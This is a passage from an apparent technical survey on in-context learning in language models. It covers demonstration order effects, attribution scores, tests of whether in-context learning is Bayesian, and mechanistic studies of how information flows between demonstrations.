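Amit concludes that isolation is the main source of the improvement. But how much each change contributes depends on which is made first. Restarting the positions raises the rate by 3.9 points under an ordinary mask and lowers it by 3.7 points once the candidates are isolated. So there is no single figure in this experiment for how much of the order effect is due to position.

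Neither answer options nor candidate actions are demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues did apply the same combination, shared starting positions and no attention between items, to prompts with three or four image-and-text demonstrations, without retraining the models:

| Task and model | Same output in every order, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Describing faces, LLaVA | 20.8% → 93.8% | 25.9% → 18.3% |
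| Describing faces, Qwen2.5-VL | 42.7% → 92.7% | 46.7% → 47.9% |
| Describing faces, InternVL3.5 | 65.6% → 96.9% | 56.2% → 54.7% |
| Multiple choice, LLaVA | 91.1% → 97.9% | 66.0% → 65.8% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-VL | 92.8% → 97.9% | 80.2% → 79.2% |
| Multiple choice, InternVL3.5 | 93.7% → 98.5% | 83.6% → 83.1% |

The face descriptions look especially unstable partly because any change in wording counted as a different output. Accuracy changed little in most cases, so these models apparently benefited little from attention between demonstrations. That may not hold for tasks where one demonstration clarifies another.

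Fang and colleagues argue that isolating demonstrations has a drawback, since each one can't draw on the others. In their comparison, existing methods that ignore order, whether they isolate demonstrations or use prefix attention, often did worse than ordinary causal attention. Their method builds each demonstration's representation from all the others while hiding its own label. It treats every demonstration alike and beat ordinary causal attention on most tasks.

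### Rounding and the order of computation

Even with isolated options and shared positions, LLaVA gave the same answer in all orders for only 93.3% of the questions. In exact arithmetic, the figure should be 100%. The gap comes from rounding, because a computer's sum can depend on the order of its terms. If a machine adds from left to right and rounds to three significant digits after each step, 1000 + 4 + 4 gives 1000, but 4 + 4 + 1000 gives 1010.

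Cheng and colleagues confirmed this in two ways. The figure rose to 100% when they switched from a 16-bit to a 32-bit number format, and also when they kept 16 bits but always carried out the attention sums in the same order. Neither change helped the unmodified model, which stayed between 46.7% and 49.3%. Rounding therefore accounts for very little of the ordinary order effect, though it limits how small a difference an experimenter can measure.

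### Repeating the demonstrations

Repeating the demonstrations in the prompt lets early ones draw on later ones without changing the model. In the prompt A, B, A, B, the second copy of A can attend to the first copy of B. As *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) explains, every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, even with the causal mask.

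Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested seven commercial models with the whole prompt repeated. Without written reasoning, accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 tests and never fell significantly. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain came from the repeated content. The gain was larger when the answer options came before the question, as expected if repetition makes up for missing context. When the models reasoned step by step, accuracy improved in only 5 of 28 tests and fell in one. Leviathan and colleagues suggest this is because written reasoning often begins by restating the question. They did not test repeated demonstrations, only questions and lists of names.

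Simply repeating the demonstrations seems to be less useful. *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning* (2023) tested this on classification tasks with meaningless labels and found little improvement. Gong, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model can copy a repeated demonstration's label from its first occurrence, so it doesn't need to relate the input to the label.

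They solved this by limiting what each copy can attend to. With four demonstrations, the prompt becomes 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, followed by the query. Each demonstration in the final run of four can attend only to itself and the three before it. Demonstration 3, for example, can use 4, 1 and 2 but not its own first copy. The query can attend only to the final four. Compared with ordinary prompts, this improved average performance by 8.4% for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 10.5% for the 65-billion-parameter one. On exam questions with ordinary labels, the larger model improved only from 62.2% to 63.7%. Removing the causal mask altogether, without retraining, reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

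These studies measured accuracy, so they don't establish how much repetition reduces order sensitivity. Repetition also complicates removal scores, because deleting one copy of a demonstration leaves the other in place. Measuring the demonstration's whole effect requires deleting both copies.

### What order does to attribution

Suppose a prompt has two demonstrations, A and B, and the model gives the correct answer these probabilities:

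| Demonstrations before the query | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.9 |
| B, then A | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.4 |
| none | 0.2 |

Removing A lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4 in one order and from 0.5 to 0.4 in the other. These drops of 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.3, which is not the effect in either order. Even the sign of B's effect depends on the order, since removing B lowers the probability by 0.3 when it comes second and raises it by 0.1 when it comes first.

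Shapley values have the same problem, and there is more than one way to average them:

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, A then B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out, B then A | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Shapley, A then B | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Shapley, B then A | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Shapley, averaged over the two orders | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Shapley, each demonstration added at the end | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A has the higher Shapley value in both orders, but A and B have equal values in the last row. That row follows Xie and colleagues' procedure, which includes in B's value any help that A gives B. A reader who sees only "Shapley value" can't tell which of these numbers a study reported.

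The order actually used is the right one for explaining a particular answer or deciding whether to delete a line from a prompt already in use. The report should then state that order and not present a demonstration's score as a property of its content.

An average makes more sense for ranking candidates before anyone has chosen an order, or for a system that shuffles its demonstrations for each query. It is also exact for a system that averages its predictions over orders. In the example, such a system would give the answer a probability of 0.7 with both demonstrations and 0.4 without A, a difference of 0.3.

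Averaging over orderings also requires that the order carry no meaning. Chlon and colleagues restrict it to reorderings that leave the task unchanged. Their counterexample is a prompt in which the first demonstration has a special role, so moving it changes the question. Reordering would also change the task if the demonstrations built on one another or listed events in chronological order.

The average effect of removing a demonstration should be reported with its spread across orders, because an effect of 0.3 in every order has the same average as an effect of 0.5 in half the orders and 0.1 in the other half. With more than a few demonstrations, there are too many orders to test them all, so the experimenter has to sample them. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across orders, 20 random orders estimate its average with a standard error of about 0.045. That is precise enough to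 distinguish 0.3 from zero, but not to rank two demonstrations whose average effects are 0.30 and 0.28.

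## Is the model doing Bayesian inference if order changes its answer?

One theory of in-context learning treats the demonstrations as evidence about a hidden task. On this account, the model has a prior probability for each possible task, updates these probabilities using the demonstrations, and answers by averaging over the tasks that remain plausible. If the theory held exactly, Bayes' rule would also determine how much each demonstration contributed. The theory implies that order makes no difference when the demonstrations are independent examples of one task, but reordering them often changes a language model's answer.

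### Demonstrations as evidence

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), the first to propose this were Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They write the prediction as

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

A concept is a hidden variable that shapes the text, such as the task. The second factor is the posterior, the probability of a concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept.

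Suppose a model allows for only two tasks, naming capitals (prior 0.7) and naming largest cities (prior 0.3), and that each task has a 1% chance of producing the other task's answer by mistake. "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo" are equally probable under both tasks, so the posterior stays at 0.7 and 0.3, and the query "Turkey" gets "Ankara" with a probability of about 0.70. "Australia → Canberra" is 99 times as probable under the capitals task as under the largest-cities task. Adding it raises the posterior for capitals to 0.996 and the probability of "Ankara" to about 0.99.

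Training on next-word prediction could produce this behaviour because documents have hidden concepts too. A biography, for example, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that infers that a document is a biography can better predict the next words. A prompt that lists names and nationalities doesn't look like a biography, because a new name follows each nationality. Xie and colleagues prove that an ideal model still identifies the right concept if each demonstration provides more information about it than the odd transitions between demonstrations obscure. The evidence multiplies across demonstrations, so if each one halves the probability of a wrong concept relative to the right one, ten reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

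The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly and that this distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes step by step and produces each token. Later work such as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same idea to large language models.

The Bayesian account may also explain how models handle ambiguous demonstrations. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on strings of bits whose labels fitted two rules, "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits". GPT-4 consistently followed the copying rule. A Bayesian predictor would tend to do the same because a more complex family contains more rules, so each rule gets a smaller share of the prior. With five bits, there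 are 5 copying rules and 10 majority-of-three rules. If the two families start out equally probable, each copying rule has a prior of 0.10 and each majority rule 0.05. GPT-4's training data may also have contained far more copying than majority votes, which would favour the same rule.

For numerical answers, the theory splits the expected error into two parts. If f is the true value and M the model's prediction, then given the demonstrations D,

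E[(f − M)² | D] = (M − E[f | D])² + Var(f | D)

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, call the first part the Bayes gap. It measures how far the model's prediction is from the best possible one, and more training can shrink it. The second part is uncertainty about the task, which only more demonstrations can reduce. If f is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the best prediction is 2, and a model that predicts 2.5 has an expected error of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

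Their bounds on the Bayes gap apply to a transformer that averages the demonstrations with equal weights, so its predictions can't depend on their order. Equal weighting suits independent demonstrations, for which the best prediction doesn't depend on order either. But the bounds don't cover ordinary causal attention, which is where the order dependence arises.

### Coin flips in any order

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on its order. Consider a coin with an unknown probability of landing on 1, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After s ones in n flips, the Bayesian probability that the next flip is a one is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After three ones and a zero, this is 4/6 = 2/3, whatever order they came in.

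The individual predictions along the way do depend on order, but their product does not:

| Flips | Probability of each flip given the earlier ones | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 | 1/20 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 | 1/20 |

Conversely, Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, any predictor that treats sequences as exchangeable behaves as if it were averaging over a hidden variable, with the observations independent given that variable. So for independent data, exchangeability and this form of Bayesian inference are equivalent.

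Testing every order is impractical, but exchangeability implies a simpler condition, the martingale property. If a predictor generates the next few observations itself and adds them to its data, its prediction must stay the same on average, because its own samples contain no new information about the data's source. In the example, the next generated flip is a one with probability 2/3, which raises the prediction to 5/7, and a zero with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 4/7. The average is still 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3.

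A predictor can have the martingale property and still depend on order. Suppose a predictor starts at 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards each new flip. When it samples its own flips, its prediction stays the same on average, because the average flip it generates equals its current prediction. Yet it predicts 0.60 after 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.69 after 0, 1, 1, 1. Passing a martingale test therefore doesn't establish exchangeability, although failing one rules it out.

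### Feeding the model its own samples

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran such tests on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For coin flips, the procedure was:

1. Write a prompt explaining that the data are independent tosses of a coin with an unknown probability of 1, followed by 20, 50 or 100 observed flips.
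2. Let the model generate a flip, add it to the prompt, and repeat until the run reaches the chosen length.
3. Collect 200 runs, shuffling the observed flips each time.
4. Compare the average of the first half of the generated flips with that of the second half. A second statistic checks whether the link between two generated flips depends on how far apart they are.

They counted a violation when a statistic fell outside the 95% range for a Bayesian model with a uniform prior. GPT-4's interface labels the user's text and the model's text differently, so they moved each generated flip into the user's part to keep the model from distinguishing generated flips from the ones it was given.

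| Data | Length of generated run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | half the observed data | mostly within the range, except for GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3 |
| Coin flips | twice the observed data | more frequent violations |
| Coin flips, Llama and Mistral only | ten times the observed data | larger violations, with a steady drift towards 1 |
| Numbers from a bell curve with mean −1 | half the observed data | clear violations in every model but GPT-3.5 |
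| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | half the observed data | violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models tested |

GPT-3.5 was not Bayesian on the bell curve either. The prompt gave the variance as 1. A Bayesian's samples should have a slightly higher variance because the mean is uncertain, but GPT-3.5's had a variance of only 0.71. The two models trained to follow instructions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did worst, and Falck and colleagues suggest that this training may make the problem worse. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on similar data helped, but the model still failed some of the checks.

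Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This seems right for exact inference, but the long runs are weaker evidence than they look. If a model departs from Bayesian behaviour at 1% of steps, the chance of at least one departure is 22% in a run of 25 and 63% in a run of 100. Falck and colleagues note this problem, so they limited their main tests to fairly short runs and removed outlying ones. But occasional departures wouldn't obviously produce a steady drift towards 1, and the bell-curve violations appeared in short runs. The tests also don't measure how much the order of the demonstrations matters, because shuffling the observed flips averages over their order.

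In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence, and read the probability of each option directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller when they started the sequence with five answers the model had given independently, and also when they fine-tuned the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

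A stable prediction can still be a bad one. On a test of common sense, Llama was 78% accurate when it answered the question directly but only 50% accurate when it reached its prediction by answering repeatedly. When the repeated answering started with five independent answers, accuracy returned to 78%. Kim and colleagues describe the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference. Repeated answers to one question are also quite different from demonstrations, so Kim and colleagues' result does little to support the Bayesian account of in-context learning.

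### What an order effect costs

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models fail the exact test. Their reply is that a violation should count only as much as it harms prediction. They measure this harm by prequential log loss, which scores a sequence of predictions, each made before its outcome is known:

L = −Σ ln q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the outcomes really come from a Bayesian model with predictions b, the expected extra loss from using q at a given step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

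KL(b‖q) = Σ b(y) ln(b(y)/q(y)), summed over the possible outcomes y

It is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Now suppose the prompt's order g is random and the model's prediction in that order is q_g. The Bayesian prediction b doesn't depend on g. Let q̄ be the average of q_g over the orders, and E the average over g. The expected extra loss of using a single order is

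E KL(b‖q_g) = Σ b(y) [ln b(y) − E ln q_g(y)]

Adding and subtracting ln q̄(y) inside the brackets splits this in two:

E KL(b‖q_g) = KL(b‖q̄) + J, where J = Σ b(y) [ln q̄(y) − E ln q_g(y)]

The first term is the extra loss of the order-averaged prediction, and J is the additional loss from using a single order. J can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. J is zero when every order gives the same prediction.

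For the coin with three ones and a zero, b is 2/3. If the model predicts a one with probability 0.75 in one order and 0.60 in another, the average is 0.675.

| Next flip | ln q̄ | Average of ln q_g | Difference | Weight b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3930 | −0.3993 | 0.0062 | 2/3 |
| 0 | −1.1239 | −1.1513 | 0.0274 | 1/3 |

So J = 2/3 × 0.0062 + 1/3 × 0.0274 ≈ 0.013 nats. The order-averaged prediction loses only about 0.0002 nats, so nearly all the extra loss comes from using a single order.

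Log loss is not very sensitive to order effects. Even a perfect predictor would lose 0.637 nats per flip here, because the flip itself is uncertain, and a 15-point swing between orders adds only about 2%. For small swings, the added loss grows roughly with the square of the difference, so halving the swing cuts the added loss to about a quarter.

### Qwen models against a Bayesian predictor

Chlon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with exact Bayesian predictions on random sequences. With two possible symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss after 256 symbols was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than the Bayesian loss, and the 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.011 bits higher. With four possible symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (A bit is 0.69 nats.) To avoid infinite losses, they mixed 1% of a uniform prediction into each model's own.

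They also gave the models pairs of digits related by a noisy linear rule. The match was less close on this task, but it improved with more data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the extra loss fell from 0.388 bits after 25 pairs to 0.131 after 100. At 100 pairs, the mean of its predictions had a correlation of 0.988 with the Bayesian mean.

These results leave room for a non-Bayesian explanation, since after 256 symbols almost any sensible method gives similar predictions. The obvious rival is to predict each symbol by its observed frequency. For the 7-billion model with four possible symbols, the distances from each kind of prediction, in bits, were:

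| Earlier symbols | Bayesian | Observed frequency | Frequency after adding one to each count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.878 | 0.128 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.134 | 0.054 |
| 64 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 256 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The model is much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequency, but only when there is little data. Raw frequency is a weak baseline because it gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. Adding one to each count fixes this and matches the model almost as well as the Bayesian prediction does. Chlon and colleagues point out that this rule is also Bayesian, since it follows from a uniform prior, while their main reference uses a prior that adds one half. However, a program can add one to a count without representing a hidden coin. The comparison therefore rules out raw counting but doesn't distinguish a model that infers a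 hidden variable from one that has learned to smooth its counts.

There is good evidence that the 7-billion-parameter model uses counts. Chlon and colleagues found a small set of directions in its internal vectors that tracked the counts, and copied the values along those directions from one prompt's run into another's. In the two-symbol task, this restored 85% to 88% of the difference between the two prompts' predictions, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. A count doesn't depend on order, so a model that relies mainly on counts would be roughly exchangeable.

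The benefit of averaging over several orders instead of relying on one varied widely across ordinary tasks. On 1,200 exam questions with eight demonstrations, averaging over 16 orders reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's loss by only 0.0023 nats. When the prompt contained retrieved passages instead of demonstrations, the gain was 0.104 nats per token, compared with 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. A gain of 0.104 nats per token would add up to about one nat over a ten-token answer, which is hard to dismiss as small.

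### Tracing order effects to position

Chlon and colleagues attribute order sensitivity to positional encoding partly on the basis of an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. They left the model's weights and text unchanged but restarted the position numbers at each demonstration. On the Bayesian prediction task, the variance across orders fell from 0.0051 to 0.00024, a factor of about 21. The model also predicted slightly worse, with loss rising by 0.020 nats, perhaps because it had never trained on restarted positions. When the task gave the first demonstration a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66, as one would expect if the model needed position to identify that demonstration.

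They also trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips. Without positional encoding, the variance across orders was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero up to rounding. With any of four common encodings, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They conclude that the encoding, not the architecture, breaks exchangeability.

That conclusion is too broad for causal language models. Once the positional encoding was removed, the small transformers pooled their inputs in a way that ignored order by design, so the experiment didn't test the causal mask, which can itself convey order. The Qwen experiment kept the mask, and it is good evidence that position causes most of the order effect on that task. But in the work on multiple-choice options described earlier, fixing the positions alone increased order sensitivity, so the result doesn't seem to generalise.

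### Models trained for Bayesian prediction

A model with a causal mask can learn to come very close to exchangeability, though the mask doesn't guarantee it. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a small causal transformer to make Bayesian predictions. Each prompt contained 20 complete datasets followed by the start of a target dataset. Every dataset had its own rule, but all the rules in a prompt came from the same prior. The model therefore had to learn from the earlier datasets which rules were likely, and combine that with the few examples in the target dataset. This is like judging a new coin after seeing 20 others from the same mint.

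On a two-label task with 20 target examples, the model's predictions diverged by an average of just 0.005 from those of a Bayesian calculation that used the true prior. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the model was pooling all the data as if one rule had produced it, and found its predictions much closer to the correct Bayesian answer.

They then shuffled each prompt ten times. The average divergence between the predictions for two orders was 0.0002 when they shuffled the datasets and 0.0001 when they shuffled the examples within each dataset. Near a probability of one half, a divergence of 0.0002 corresponds to a difference of about one percentage point. The predictions of 0.75 and 0.60 in the coin example diverge by 0.052 on the same measure.

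This ability was limited to prompts like those in training. Zhu and colleagues trained another model on prompts with up to ten earlier datasets. Its divergence from the Bayesian answer was 0.0014 with ten datasets but 0.032 with twenty, whereas true Bayesian inference would do at least as well with more data. They attribute the larger divergence to the unfamiliar length of the prompts.

The causal model showed a different weakness on real temperature records. When training and test data covered the same seasons, two earlier datasets improved its predictions, and it beat a version that treated those datasets as an unordered set. But when it trained on the first half of the year and predicted the second half, the earlier datasets raised its loss from −0.39 to 7.13. (Log loss can be negative for continuous quantities.) The unordered version's loss was −0.20. Ignoring order seems to have kept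 that version from relying on patterns that no longer held.

Like the small models in the gradient-descent studies, these were trained only on the kind of problem they later solved, so they provide little evidence about ordinary language models.

### Explaining a single prompt

Someone could still defend an exact Bayesian account by dropping exchangeability. Xie and colleagues' theory doesn't strictly require it, because order matters in a hidden Markov model, and the small models they trained were sensitive to the order of examples. Order also matters in most text, so it may be reasonable for a language model's predictions to depend on it. But any set of predictions can be called Bayesian if the hidden concepts are unrestricted, because a single concept could include all of the model's order effects. The account is testable only if it specifies the concepts and their prior in advance. The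 specification most people have in mind, independent examples of one task, fails as an exact description.

The claim that the model's predictions are approximately Bayesian is easier to defend. It explains why more demonstrations help, why ambiguous ones lead to uncertain predictions or favour simple rules, and roughly how well some models predict simple sequences. However, the evidence that predictions closely match Bayesian ones comes mostly from sequences resembling coin flips, and even there it doesn't show that the model represents a hidden task.

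This approximation isn't accurate enough to explain a single answer. In the coin example, removing any one of the ones lowers an exact Bayesian's prediction from 2/3 to 3/5, a leave-one-out effect of 0.067. Reordering changes the prediction of the model that answers 0.75 or 0.60 by 0.15, more than twice that effect, even though the model loses only 0.013 nats on average. The Qwen results don't exclude swings of this size. Chlon and colleagues prove a bound under which an average extra loss of 0.020 bits allows typical differences between orders of up to about 17 percentage points, although the actual differences may be much smaller.

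Bayes' rule might therefore give a fair estimate of a demonstration's average effect over many orders, but not of its effect in one particular order. In the example, the prediction averaged over orders is 0.675, close to 2/3.

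## How does information travel between demonstrations inside the model?

Scoring demonstrations one by one would be easiest to justify if the model also processed them one by one. Suppose each demonstration produced its own internal estimate of the task, u(xᵢ, yᵢ), and the last token of the prompt added these up:

task estimate = u(x₁, y₁) + u(x₂, y₂) + … + u(xₙ, yₙ)

Under the causal mask, "Japan → Tokyo" can draw on an earlier "France → Paris" before the last token reads either of them. This flow from earlier demonstrations into the representations of later ones is called contextualization, and the gathering of information at the last token is called aggregation. Additive scores are safest where the model relies on aggregation alone, because deleting a demonstration then removes one term and leaves the others unchanged.

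### Induction heads, function vectors and patching

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the previous token to each token's representation. When the current token is A, the induction head attends to a position that follows an earlier A and copies the token there. Given "Japan Tokyo … Japan", it predicts "Tokyo". Strict matching doesn't work for a new query such as "Peru", which hasn't appeared before, so accounts of in-context learning based on induction heads usually include matching between similar items too.

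A function vector is an internal activation that represents the task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* describes the usual way to find one, which comes from earlier work by Todd and colleagues:

1. Average each attention head's output at the last token over many ordinary prompts for a task.
2. Shuffle the labels in the demonstrations, so that they no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

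The attention heads that most raise the probability of the correct answer are called function-vector heads, and the sum of their outputs is the function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on the prompt "Peru →", with no demonstrations, can make the model answer "Lima".

Step 3 is an example of activation patching, which replaces part of one run of the model with the corresponding part of another. Tao and colleagues used it to swap one query's internal answer into another prompt. Patching shows what information the model uses, whereas a classifier trained on internal vectors can also find information that the model does not use.

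### Cutting the links between demonstrations

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova and colleagues used patching to test whether processing each demonstration separately is enough. They represented the prompt as a graph whose nodes are the inputs, the outputs and the separators between them. An arrow from an earlier node to a later one represents all the later node's attention to the earlier one, across every layer and head.

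To stop information from passing directly from "France" to "Japan", the researchers ran the model on a corrupted prompt with random words in place of every input and output. When "Japan" attended to "France", it received the keys and values from the corrupted run, while every other token still received the original ones. The corrupted prompt had the same separators and number of tokens, so token positions didn't change and the format stayed visible, an advantage over deletion.

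Separate processing needs only three kinds of arrow: from each input to its own output, from each output to the last token, and from the query to the last token. Bakalova and colleagues disabled almost everything else in Gemma-2 2B, a model with about two billion weights, and tested it on five word tasks. With ten demonstrations, the accuracies were:

| Task | Full model | Separate processing | With links added |
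|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 100% | 96% | none needed |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalize a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |

When the model processed each demonstration separately, it reached at least 85% of its full accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the other two. For most tasks, the added links ran from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output. Capitalization needed links from each output to all later outputs. With the added links, the model reached at least 90% of its full accuracy on every task. Each figure comes from only 100 test prompts, so the one-point gain on past tenses could easily be chance, but the gains on the last two tasks are far too large for that.

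Some of the gain on capitals comes from the last link in the chain of inputs, which runs from the last demonstration's input to the query rather than between demonstrations. With a single demonstration, this is the only link added, and it doubled accuracy from 23% to 46%.

The two hard tasks also gave different results in larger models. In the 27-billion-parameter version, processing the demonstrations separately gave 80% on capitals, against 89% for the full model, but only 34% on capitalization, against 100%. So a larger model doesn't necessarily depend less on links between demonstrations.

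The models never trained with their links disabled, and might have managed without them if they had. Bakalova and colleagues partly addressed this by training small transformers from scratch on linear regression, with some links missing throughout training. The models limited to processing demonstrations separately learned a good deal, but the shallow ones did clearly worse than models with every link. Adding links between outputs closed most or all of the gap. So at least in regression, the links are useful even when a model can adapt to their absence during training.

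### What the links carry

Bakalova and colleagues then replaced the information on particular links with information from altered prompts. Substituting other correct pairs, such as different countries with their capitals, on the links from outputs to the last token did not lower accuracy. These links therefore pass on the task rather than the particular words. Mismatched pairs, such as "France → London", made the model fail on four of the five tasks.

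The exception was the athlete-to-sport task, where the model kept over 90% of its accuracy with mismatched pairs. Apparently, the demonstrations only had to show that the inputs were athletes and the outputs were sports. For tasks of this kind only, this offers an internal explanation for Min and colleagues' finding that random labels often do little harm.

The links between demonstrations mostly carried information about what type of thing the inputs and outputs were. When the task paired countries with cities, links between inputs conveyed that the inputs were countries, and links between outputs conveyed that the outputs were cities. In the capitalization task with three demonstrations, the links between outputs also seemed to carry some of the rule. When the type information was missing, the model often copied the query or another word from the prompt instead of answering.

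The demonstration "France → Paris" can therefore help by establishing that "Japan" belongs to a list of countries. Almost any other country would establish this too, so a leave-one-out score probably won't reflect this help in a long prompt.

### Ambiguous demonstrations

Links between demonstrations matter more when the demonstrations are ambiguous. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same present and past forms, so "put → put" fits both the past-tense task and copying. Bakalova and colleagues built prompts in which seven of the ten demonstrations were of this kind. The full model was 95% accurate on these prompts. When the demonstrations were processed separately, accuracy was 56%, compared with 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts, and most of the errors were copies of the query. Adding only the links between neighbouring demonstrations raised accuracy from 56% to 68%. Adding a wider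 set, including links through the separators, raised it to about 90%.

The separators mattered little in the ordinary tasks, but the corrupted prompts kept them in place, so they could still indicate the format. This result therefore need not conflict with the large effects that Bai and colleagues found for template tokens.

There are two ways that links might resolve the ambiguity. "Put → put" could learn from "make → made" that the task is past tenses, or "make → made" could become more influential because the model has seen ambiguous lines. To find out which, Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the last token read from one group of demonstrations with keys and values from prompts containing only ambiguous or only clear ones:

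| Demonstrations replaced | Source of the replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 90% |
| ambiguous | all-ambiguous prompt | 90% |
| ambiguous | all-clear prompt | 94% |
| clear | all-ambiguous prompt | 2% |
| clear | all-clear prompt | 46% |

In the last row, accuracy fell by about half when the model had processed the clear past-tense demonstrations among other clear ones, even though the last token could still attend to them. A clear demonstration seems to have its full effect only if its representation contains information from the ambiguous lines around it.

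A causal mask lets each demonstration draw only on earlier ones, so the same clear demonstration may contribute more when it follows ambiguous ones, apart from any effect of its distance from the query. Bakalova and colleagues placed the ambiguous demonstrations at random and didn't test this directly.

### The task vector as a weighted sum

The patches above replaced keys and values together, so they can't show whether contextualization changes how much attention a demonstration receives or the content it passes on. Entang Wang, Bakalova and colleagues separated these effects in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. They tested six Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on five ordinary word tasks and five ambiguous ones.

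They first asked whether a prompt's function vector is a sum of contributions from its demonstrations. To get the contribution of demonstration i, they let the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting function vector, vᵢ. They then fitted

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v is the function vector of the whole prompt. Each position had one weight, shared across a batch of prompts. The fit was close, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 between the sum and the real vector. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction.) Adding the fitted sum to prompts without demonstrations also reproduced most of the real vector's effect on the answers.

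Some additivity is inevitable because the output of attention is a weighted sum of values. But the attention weights normally vary with the prompt, so one fixed set might not have fit a whole batch. A better reason for caution is that much of the match comes from a direction that all prompts for a task share. Contributions taken from the wrong prompts for the same task still gave cosines of about 0.80 to 0.85. A small check with 20 demonstrations gave cosines between 0.85 and 0.97, so the fit may worsen somewhat as prompts get longer.

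Each vᵢ also depends on context, which the formula doesn't show. The last token's attention is restricted when measuring vᵢ, but demonstration i has still attended to the demonstrations before it. So v₂ is the second demonstration's contribution when it follows the first, and it could differ in another prompt.

The weights depend on context too. Wang and colleagues compared the normal model with a version in which the demonstrations and the query couldn't attend to one another, while the last token could still attend to them all. These are the fitted weights for past-tense prompts with five demonstrations, of which the second and fourth were clear:

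| | 1st | 2nd (clear) | 3rd | 4th (clear) | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Linked | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Links between the parts of the prompt raised the clear demonstrations' share of the total weight from 46% to 77%. Each weight is an average over many prompts, so the table doesn't show how the weights vary across prompts.

The attention of the function-vector heads changed in the same way. In past-tense prompts where three of the ten demonstrations were clear, those three received 32% of the attention when all the demonstrations were isolated from each other, close to the 30% an equal split would give. With links between demonstrations, they received 61%. In ordinary prompts, where every demonstration was clear, the heads gave more attention to later demonstrations when they were isolated, and links made the attention more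 even.

### Routing and content

To find out which change improved the function vector, Wang and colleagues separated attention into routing, which the queries and keys determine, and content, which the values supply. The experimenters could take either part from the isolated run (0) or the linked run (1), which gives four combinations. They measured the quality F of each resulting function vector by how accurately the model answered, without demonstrations, once they had added the vector. The contribution of routing is

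φ(routing) = ½ [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

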